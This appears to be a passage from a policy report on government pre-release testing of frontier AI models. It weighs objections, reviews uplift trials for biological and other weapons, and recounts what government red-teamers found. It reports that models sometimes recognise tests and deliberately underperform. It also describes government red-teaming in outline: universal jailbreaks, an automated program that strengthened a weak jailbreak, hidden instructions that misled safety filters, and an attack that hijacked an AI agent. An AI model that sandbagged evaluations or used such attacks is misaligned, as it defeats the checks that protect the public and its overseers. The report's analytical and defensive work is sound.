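As remedies, the committee suggested measuring how new policies affect competition, appointing people to argue against proposals, and publishing draft technical standards for comment. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes that the groups that respond to a company's safety reports should be independent of that company, with rules requiring its staff to step aside. These measures would take some time and sacrifice some expertise, since the people with the fewest conflicts of interest often know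 the least about the newest models.

Companies would still have influence if governments stayed out, because they would then write all the rules themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25 per cent on stating its risk tolerance in terms outsiders can verify. So although regulatory capture is a serious argument against giving a few large firms a say in who may compete with them, it is not a good reason to leave those firms unsupervised.

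### False assurance

An official test could make people less careful. A developer might cut its own testing, a hospital might buy a model without checking it, and a court might accept the test as proof that the developer took proper care. If the test missed something important, people could be worse off than with no test.

Tests of language models miss some dangers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian MPs that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If testers make n independent attempts to get a harmful answer and all fail, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 failed attempts, the rate could still be one in 1,000, and attackers who made a million similar attempts might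 succeed 1,000 times. Real attackers would do better, because they would reuse whatever worked.

Developers have had the same difficulty. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive evaluation, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that leading models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and Mehta cites research in which models deliberately underperformed. A low test score may therefore be a poor guide to what a model would do for a real user.

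A test just before release can also give false comfort, because it comes too late to prevent harm during development. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes experiments at AI companies that led to cyberattacks on other organisations in summer 2026. The companies had not released the models involved, though no outsider had set out to misuse them.

These limits are a reason not to present a test as a certificate of safety. They are a much weaker objection to a test that produces a list of faults, because fixing a real fault is useful even if others remain. Mehta similarly argues that a heavily tested model isn't always safer, but that we know less about an untested one. Mehta also proposes giving less credit for testing hours when the testers had limited access. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 hours of using a model only through its ordinary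 interface would count as 200 hours with full access to its weights.

Testers can reduce the danger by publishing what they examined, how long they had and what they could not check. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends repeating the affected tests after any important change to a model, including giving it new tools. Officials can also avoid suggesting that testing is enough. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that testing is not enough and that countries must strengthen their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). It is unclear whether buyers will read the caveats or just remember that the government tested the model.

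### Misuse by the state itself

Officials who test a model before its release learn what it can do before most defenders have heard of it. Suppose a new model can find hundreds of unknown flaws in widely used software. The testers could report the flaws to the software's makers, or an intelligence agency could keep them secret and use them for hacking.

The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years instead of reporting it to Microsoft. In 2017, hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and others used that tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. A government that kept flaws in language models secret could similarly cause the kind of damage that testing is supposed to prevent.

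A government can also use its relationship with developers to pressure them. The government that asks for their cooperation also buys models, awards contracts and grants export licences, so it can punish a company for an unrelated disagreement. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a worrying example of state control over AI companies. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) notes that the American testing centre is still part of the Commerce Department and so answers to a political appointee.

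Excluding officials from pre-release testing would only briefly keep models from intelligence agencies, which can use most models once they are public and can download the open-weight ones. Early access may give agencies only a few extra weeks, but a model's flaws are most valuable then because nobody has fixed them.

Rules could limit the danger. Testers could use the model on the developer's computers without holding its weights. The law could require them to report software flaws to whoever can fix them, and forbid them to pass the flaws to hacking units. An independent inspector with security clearance could check that they complied. But one of the best reasons for involving governments is that they have secret knowledge of attackers and weapons, and much of it comes from the agencies that also hack. Stricter separation from those agencies would leave a testing body with less of that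 knowledge.

The public would find it hard to tell whether such rules were working, since breaches would be secret too. This makes the objection harder to answer than the worry about capture, which leaves more public traces. Its weight depends heavily on the government, and it might be decisive where courts and legislators cannot supervise the intelligence services.

### Free speech in the United States

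The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, compel it, or pressure others into suppressing it, and all three limits could affect AI policy. The free-speech group FIRE argues that the law should treat the tools that produce knowledge as inseparable from the knowledge itself, as it does with the printing press. On that view, stopping a company from publishing a model's weights would be much like stopping it from publishing a book.

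A similar US effort failed in the 1990s, when the government used export controls to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Kapoor and Narayanan recount how court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on distributing any bomb-making instructions online. The version that became law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

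However, courts have not always treated technical information as ordinary speech. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) describes two mushroom hunters who relied on an encyclopaedia in 1988, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost in a federal appeals court in 1991. But the judges distinguished the ideas in a book from aeronautical charts, which they compared to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also count as a product. Language models share some features with books and some with tools like charts and compasses.

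Compulsory disclosure can also conflict with free speech protections. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Courts are more willing to let the government require businesses to report plain facts. A law that required a developer to report how many questions about pathogens its model answered correctly would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that required its opinion on the likelihood of catastrophe.

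Even voluntary cooperation can raise constitutional questions if officials back it with a threat. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York official who had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. The justices held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties to suppress views they dislike. A developer could make a similar complaint if officials threatened its contracts until it agreed to change what its model says. The pressure that might make a voluntary agreement effective could therefore also make it unlawful.

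The constitutional objection is strongest against a power to block the publication of open weights. It does not prevent a government from sharing intelligence with companies or testing a model that a developer voluntarily provides. Britain has no equivalent constitutional barrier. Its courts protect free expression, but the law allows proportionate restrictions for public safety, and judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

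### Foreign developers and open-weight models

Attackers can still use models from companies that don't cooperate with the government. The security blog Educated Guesswork concludes that safeguards cannot stop sophisticated users, because open models that lack safeguards are already powerful enough for many purposes.

Open-weight models have come very close to the leading closed ones on some biological tests. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well, according to Zhang, and the best models came within five points of human experts' estimated score. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b could add new biological risk.

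Controls also weaken as training gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, a capability that first costs $100 million would cost $1 million after four years, which thousands of organisations could afford.

Toner argues that a government can follow the most advanced models by watching a small number of companies with enormous data centres, but that keeping one particular capability out of everyone's hands, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, requires watching more and more people as the cost of that capability falls. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until officials had to inspect anyone with a large plot of land. Preventing AI-assisted terrorism is the second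 kind of task, so she thinks strict controls would eventually become both oppressive and ineffective.

Cooperating with a few willing firms therefore cannot keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers indefinitely, but it can help a government learn what less cooperative developers will probably offer later. A government can also test any open-weight model, American or Chinese, without permission once it can be downloaded. By then it cannot prevent the release, but there may still be time to warn hospitals or software companies. Officials can also work with willing open-weight developers before a release, as they can with closed ones.

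The value of the warning depends on how quickly defenders can use it. If an open-weight model catches up after six months and a water company needs two years to replace vulnerable equipment, the company will be exposed for 18 months. Toner admits that the buffer could be too short, and that a new technique might suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. Testing willing firms' models buys time for other defences, but will achieve little if nobody builds them. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, predicts that those defences will look more like cybersecurity and fraud prevention than the control of nuclear weapons.

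### Officials who lack skill and speed

Governments pay less than AI companies, hire more slowly and write rules even more slowly. By the time officials understand a model, its developer may have replaced it. The Lords committee heard repeatedly that Britain's public sector had limited expertise and needed closer links with industry. Kapoor and Narayanan say that decades of accumulated procedures and opportunities to veto decisions have weakened the US government's ability to act. Mehta notes that the American testing centre also cannot require companies to report AI incidents.

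Acting early without understanding the technology can be as bad as acting late. The Lords committee cited the Red Flag Act of 1865, which required a person to walk in front of each motor vehicle with a red flag, as an example of acting too early. As an example of acting late, it noted that British drivers did not have to wear seatbelts until 1983, although seatbelts were invented in 1885.

But officials don't need to match a company's engineers to be useful. Kornbluh reports that in 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, posed as would-be attackers. They got four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, to produce usable plans for a bombing and for attacking the power grid, and needed under 12 hours for each. Government staff can evidently find serious weaknesses without building a frontier model. The exercise doesn't show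 whether they can find subtle ones, or whether the companies already knew about the weaknesses the investigators found.

A weak state is also a problem for people who prefer downstream defences. Securing thousands of hospitals, schools and power stations takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government is not known for being good at this. A testing team of a few hundred specialists is a much smaller undertaking, so officials who couldn't manage one probably couldn't manage the larger task either.

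### Which objections would defeat any state role

The most fundamental objection is that officials may lack the necessary skill, because even a well-designed programme fails if the people running it contribute nothing. A programme specific to AI would also be unjustified if language models added very little risk, or if the same money could be better spent elsewhere. The other objections mostly concern officials' powers, whom they work with and who supervises them. The danger of state misuse could still rule out early government access to models in a country that cannot control its intelligence agencies.

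| Objection | What it counts against | What would bear it out |
|---|---|---|
| Small marginal risk | Any AI-specific role | People using the best models do no better at dangerous tasks than people with only pre-AI tools |
| Neglect of present harms | Any role that displaces more valuable work | Money or staff leave programmes that prevent more harm |
| Capture | Licensing and closed rule-making | Rules drive out small firms without reducing risk, or testers soften findings to keep their access |
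| False assurance | Certificates and pass marks | Developers or buyers drop their own checks after an official test |
| State misuse | Early access without outside supervision | Agencies keep software flaws secret, or officials punish firms over unrelated disputes |
| US constitutional limits | Bans on publication, some compulsory disclosure and coerced agreements | Courts strike down comparable measures |
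| Missing developers | Reliance on willing firms alone | Attackers use models from elsewhere before defenders can act on warnings |
| Lack of skill and speed | Any role that officials cannot staff | Government testers find nothing that companies missed, or report too late for anyone to act |

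## Controlled trials of whether models help people cause mass harm

Researchers can partly test the objection that language models add little risk. They can give some people a model and others only earlier tools, then compare how well the groups do at a dangerous task or a harmless substitute. In one such trial, models helped novices a great deal in answering hard biology questions on a computer. In the largest laboratory trial, models made little difference to how many novices finished the work.

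### How an uplift trial works

Most participants in uplift trials are novices, because much of the worry about misuse is about people who couldn't attempt it without a model. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. If participants chose, the most motivated might all choose the models, and any advantage from their motivation would look like uplift. With random assignment, such differences between the groups arise only by chance.

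No ethical trial could have people make a weapon, so some trials ask for a written plan that nobody will carry out. Others use proxy tasks, which are harmless but need similar skills, such as producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Assessors then score the results without knowing who had access to a model. Participants' effort or confidence may still be affected by knowing whether they have one.

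In several trials, developers turned off some of the model's safeguards, so the results show how much help the model could give without them, which may be more than the public version would. James Zhang lists two other common misuse tests, automated question sets and expert red-teaming. Those mainly show what a model can produce, while an uplift trial shows what people manage to do with it.

### Written attack plans

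RAND, a non-profit research organisation, and OpenAI published early trials at the start of 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in RAND's trial, 15 teams planned a biological attack with or without a model. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The p-value was 0.64, so if models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in 64 per cent of such trials. With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

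OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. Both studies tested models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 had more influence on a release decision. Novices wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with access to the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, according to Gupta and colleagues. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) explains that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for dangerous uplift, so Anthropic released it in May 2025 with stronger safeguards.

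That decision was based on several tests, and the trial alone would have been weak evidence. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. In a group that small, one unusually able person can shift the average a lot. Anthropic had also found that even the best plan written with an earlier model's help contained mistakes that would have made the plan fail.

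Amazon ran a much larger trial before releasing one of its models. Gupta and colleagues collected attack plans from 527 people with little scientific training, who each worked on a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. Some planned with the model and some without it. Others planned without it, then used it to revise their plans. Experts scored the plans blind, and each plan received four to six ratings.

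Amazon counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people wrote a new plan and when they revised an old one. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological ones showed the least uplift. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and found no material uplift when it repeated the test. A radiological device is more likely to contaminate a district than to kill 1,000 people, so the radiological result is more relevant to economic damage than to mass death.

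The strict test reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss. A model that greatly helped people write plans from scratch, but didn't help them revise, would be classed as harmless. The experts also rated the model's scientific instruction as expert-level or better in 19 per cent of the biological plans and 69 per cent of the chemical ones, so people can evidently receive expert-level advice without producing a much better plan.

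Some companies compare their model with another model instead of with internet search. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of this kind, done only on paper, that found no significant difference between Beam, an open-weight model, and the other model. This comparison can't show how much Beam adds to a search engine.

### Biology questions on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a large effect. Most of them work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, or SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. In their study, 57 novices attempted eight sets of difficult biology tasks and had up to 13 hours for some of them. Those given access to models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

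Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a large effect equal to a factor of about three and a half. The published headline result is that they were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the ratio of right to wrong answers with models, about 18 to 82, with the ratio without them, about 5 to 95.

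On a test of practical virology, novices scored 5.1 per cent without language models and 27.7 per cent with them. Experts without models scored 22.2 per cent. The novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets where Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.

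The one exception was a virology design task, on which novices with models scored slightly lower than those without (53 against 58 per cent). Both groups had received the key research paper beforehand, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage because nobody had to find the right source. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

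The size of the effect may make the design seem stronger than it was. Ten people without a science background answered the six sets of written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models in a fixed order. The other 47 participants did the programming tasks. Each of the ten answered many questions, but more answers from the same people can't show how well other novices would do.

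### Novices in a laboratory

Early in 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. It was unclear whether a novice could use such answers to do laboratory work successfully. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, tested this that summer with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

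*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Participants came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 could use only the internet. All participants had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

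The main measure was whether people completed three tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Two couriers who took no part in the scoring mixed the samples from both groups so that assessors couldn't tell which group each sample came from. The team registered its main measure before the trial began, but made the virus task easier to pass after the sessions had ended and before anyone learned which group had done better.

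Four people with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Models may have helped more with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant. But this was one of several secondary comparisons, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance.

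Hong and colleagues also tracked how far people got, and the group with language models did better at 21 of the 22 steps. They pooled the tasks statistically and estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that the models helped somewhat, but the pooled analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers chose it after seeing that few people had finished.

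An earlier pilot study at Los Alamos, an American national laboratory, had similar results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared an OpenAI reasoning model with internet search in a trial where ten novices tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Those with the model did somewhat better, but ten people are far too few to tell a modest benefit from luck.

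### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

A novice answering questions on a computer can score a point by copying the model's answer without understanding it, but in a laboratory they have to put the answer into practice and notice when something goes wrong. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

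A single failure also matters more in laboratory work than on a written test, because one failed step can stop a person from finishing the whole sequence. If models raised success at growing cells from 55 to 69 per cent but made no difference to the later tasks, the number of people in a group of 76 who finished the sequence would rise from five to about six. That difference would be too small to detect. A written test with many separate questions would record the help with that one stage directly.

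Choosing the wrong materials or method also held participants back. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the notebooks and chat logs from the DNA task. Of the 56 participants with models whom the original analysis had counted as requesting the right materials, they found that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Many of the others had requested several possible materials and then used the wrong ones, and a few had chosen the wrong method. Only 12 participants succeeded, which is 21 per cent of the 56, so most had seemed to fail at the manual work. Among those who began that work with a sound plan, the success rate may have been as high as 41 per cent.

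The models had often given wrong advice about these choices, which needed no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. They can't know whether the people who received bad advice would have succeeded with good advice, but their reanalysis gives a specific reason to expect more uplift if someone repeated the trial today.

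### What a null result can exclude

The Active Site trial found no significant difference between the two completion rates, but this does not mean the rates were the same. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with models cutting the rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The trial was less informative than planned because the tasks were so hard that few people finished them. The team had expected 18.8 per cent of people to finish without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual completion rates, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a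 rise in the completion rate from 5 to 10 per cent.

Catastrophic misuse could depend on much lower rates of success than that. Suppose one novice in 1,000 could complete the work with the internet alone and one in 100 could with a model, a tenfold uplift. A trial the size of Active Site's would still have a 43 per cent chance of producing no successes in either group.

The trial did show that mid-2025 models didn't enable most novices to do this work in eight weeks, even if people might have expected otherwise from the models' scores on written tests. If 4 people out of 77 succeed, the true rate for similar people under the same conditions is unlikely to be above about 13 per cent.

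### How quickly the results age

Hong and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, six months after the last laboratory session. Developers released several stronger models in those six months, and each release makes a null result less reassuring. A finding of uplift can also go out of date, as Amazon's did after the company changed its model.

Developers' own reports are more recent. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone on a written task about reconstructing a virus. Anthropic went further in its September *System Card* (2026), concluding that Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can access directly, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company thought, with some uncertainty, that the model could not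 yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of Anthropic's tests of the next version, Mythos 5.2, on tasks about rare earths and about viruses that infect bacteria. Each task had 16 participants, and 13 on the virus task and 14 on the rare earths task said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new or important.

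These are people's opinions about how they would have done without the model. A control group would measure that directly. People's opinions about this can be unreliable. During the Active Site trial, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models were helping. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the new model had not crossed the company's next biological threshold but objected that it was unclear what result would have counted as crossing it.

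### Hacking tests

Researchers test cyber skills differently, mostly without human participants, because a model can attempt a whole attack on a computer by itself. In some tests, the model has to find or exploit flaws in software. AISI also builds simulated networks in which the model must complete a long series of steps to reach a target, and failing an early step can prevent it from attempting the rest. Two models, including GPT-5.5, had completed these simulations by spring 2026.

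Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cyber tests, including ones based on the Firefox browser and on open-source software. It kept a wide safety margin in the public version's filters, even though they would also block some harmless work.

A cyber test comes much closer to the real activity than a written plan for a biological attack does, because finding a flaw in actual software is the same task whether a tester or a criminal asks for it. The cyberattacks that followed from AI companies' experiments in summer 2026 also show that models' skills can work against real organisations. But a real target may have staff who notice an intruder and shut down the affected machines, and a simulated network may not. Causing tens of billions of pounds in damage would also take much more than a successful break-in.

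Tests of models working alone can't measure uplift either. A skilled criminal may already be able to do what the model did, while a novice may not know what to ask for. To measure uplift in hacking, researchers would need to compare people with and without models, as the biology trials do. That comparison may become less important as models do more of the work, since an attacker would then need little more than a goal and access to a model.

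### Who ran the trials and paid for them

AI companies have run or helped fund much of this research. They have an interest in finding little uplift because they want to release their models, though a company may also gain from a reputation for powerful models or for caution. Active Site's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Each had one representative on the trial's advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and registering the main measure in advance made it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

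| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with models | Who ran or funded it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Written attack plan | No significant difference | RAND |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Written biology tasks | Small gains, not significant | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Few | Written acquisition plan | 2.53 times the score | Anthropic |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 | Laboratory work | Small gain, not significant | Los Alamos, with model access from OpenAI |
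| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology tasks on a computer | Accuracy up from 5% to just over 17% | Scale AI and SecureBio |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without | Active Site; funders included the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | Written attack plans | Material uplift for radiological plans only | Amazon, with the consultancy Nemesys Insights |

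Ranking models by the figures in this table would be a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written, computer and laboratory studies. It recommends measuring separately how much models help people find information, plan, fix problems, do the physical work and recover from failure.

### From a proxy task to an attack

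In some ways, Active Site's participants had an easier task than an attacker would. They had a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, so they didn't have to buy anything suspicious or hide what they were doing. They also didn't have to turn the product into a weapon or combine the tasks into one continuous process, which people may fail to do even if they can do each task separately.

In other ways, the participants' task was harder than an attacker's might be. They worked alone, without advice, and had to stop after eight weeks. Attackers might have colleagues, several years and a stronger motive than hourly pay and a bonus. They might also choose something simpler than making a virus from its genetic sequence. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society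 shouldn't rely on people's inexperience for protection. If they are right, the possible improvement in growing cells may matter more than the reassuringly low completion rate for the full series of tasks.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, they would associate that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This fits the view that laboratory skill is one of several obstacles.

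Average novices may also be the wrong people to study, since the danger probably comes from a few unusually capable attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that organised groups can pool their skills and equipment, so they can act on information more easily than someone working alone. A small gain could matter more for a state programme, which already has experts. Both laboratory trials recruited novices, so they can't show how much a current model would help a trained biologist in the laboratory.

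## What government testers have found in developers' models

Government testers have found serious flaws in the safeguards of leading models, and developers have fixed many of them. One developer had evidently missed at least two of these flaws, which were in a product it had already tested and released. It is less clear whether testers outside government could have found the flaws too. The clearest case for needing government testers concerns nuclear weapons.

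### How a joint test works

A joint test begins with an access agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI's agreements let officials test models before and after release and do research with the developer.

The developer then supplies one or more versions of the model. As in some of the uplift trials, testers need a version with reduced safeguards to find out what the model can do. They also need the version the public will use to find out whether the safeguards work. Anthropic provided versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could work out an attack on a weakly defended version and then adapt it to stronger ones. Testers could also see from the unprotected models what a complete harmful answer looked like, which helped them judge how much an attack had obtained.

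Specialists from other parts of government may help with the tests. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agency helped with the cyber tests of o1, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biological tests. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, whose experts from several agencies give feedback on the evaluations. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings.

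The testers ask the model questions, give it tasks to do with software tools, and have a scientist probe it in conversation. Red-teamers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new jailbreak for each one.

Finally, the testers report what they found, the developer changes the safeguards, and the testers try again, because a fix may stop one attack and leave a similar one working. OpenAI and AISI repeated this cycle between May and August 2025 and met about once a week. Anthropic kept daily communication channels with its testers at critical times.

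### The joint tests of late 2024

The American and British institutes, which then had their earlier names, jointly tested two models in late 2024. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second was OpenAI's o1. They gave their findings to each developer before it released the model. Each institute used its own tests and compared the new model with several existing ones. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and its o1 counterpart give these scores, among others:

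| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cyber challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |

In the cyber tests, o1 did better than the older models on the American institute's tests but worse than at least one of them on the British institute's. Some of the gaps were tiny. On the American challenges, Claude solved 13 out of 40 and the best comparison model solved 14. The copy of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using software tools. They worked around its errors, but thought a better-tuned version might have scored higher.

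In biology, the American institute found that both models answered research questions about as well as the comparison models. Claude mostly scored well below human experts, but it sometimes beat them when the testers gave it software for analysing biological data. The British institute withheld its biology findings.

Both institutes easily got round Claude's safeguards. In most cases the US institute needed only jailbreaks that were already public. NIST observed that this matched earlier research on other models, so the result probably didn't surprise Anthropic. The o1 summary contains no safeguard results. The institutes described all of these findings as preliminary, because they had limited time and resources.

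These tests showed that rival companies would let officials examine a model before its release, but they are poor evidence that officials could find something a company had missed. In its summaries, NIST mentions no flaw that was new to the developer and no change that either company made as a result.

### Flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed

Better evidence came in September 2025, when both companies described what the institutes had found in their products. One product was ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and visit websites for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI had early access to it and then attacked the released version.

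CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in an OpenAI agent. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined them with an attack on the AI model itself, and this worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

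OpenAI had already tested and released the product, so this is the best evidence that government testers can find something a developer has missed. But the flaws endangered users' accounts, and an attack on those would normally fall far short of a catastrophe. Finding the flaws took both conventional hacking skill and knowledge of AI, and private security firms can also hire people with both. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that CAISI needed secret information.

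AISI's work with OpenAI dealt more directly with catastrophic misuse. AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some reports led OpenAI to change the software, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its filters. Testing the model alone would not have revealed several of the weaknesses, because they came from how the product's parts worked together, which let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

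By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Its experts could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and triggered many alarms in the process. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing one.

OpenAI also gave AISI advantages that real attackers lack. The testers saw unreleased prototypes, internal policies and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI turned off its system for banning accounts. These advantages let them find more flaws in the time they had, but some of those flaws would have been much harder for a criminal to discover. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to how many flaws a criminal would have found.

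Both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a series of filters meant to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several weaknesses. For example, the filters missed some harmful requests that testers had disguised, and hidden instructions could mislead the filters. The testers also built a program that gradually improved a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one.

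The most consequential result that either company reported was a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness in place. The testers found the weakness with a great deal of inside help, including design documents, lists of known flaws and the filters' scores for each attempt.

Anthropic contrasts this work with its public bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. In its experience, bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams can find subtler problems. The company also says governments have expertise in intelligence and national security. But most of its examples involve how filters process text, and a private team with the same documents and skills might have found those weaknesses too.

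### A filter for nuclear weapons questions

Anthropic needed secret knowledge to spot dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, so it turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, then listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list's classification low enough for Anthropic's staff to read it.

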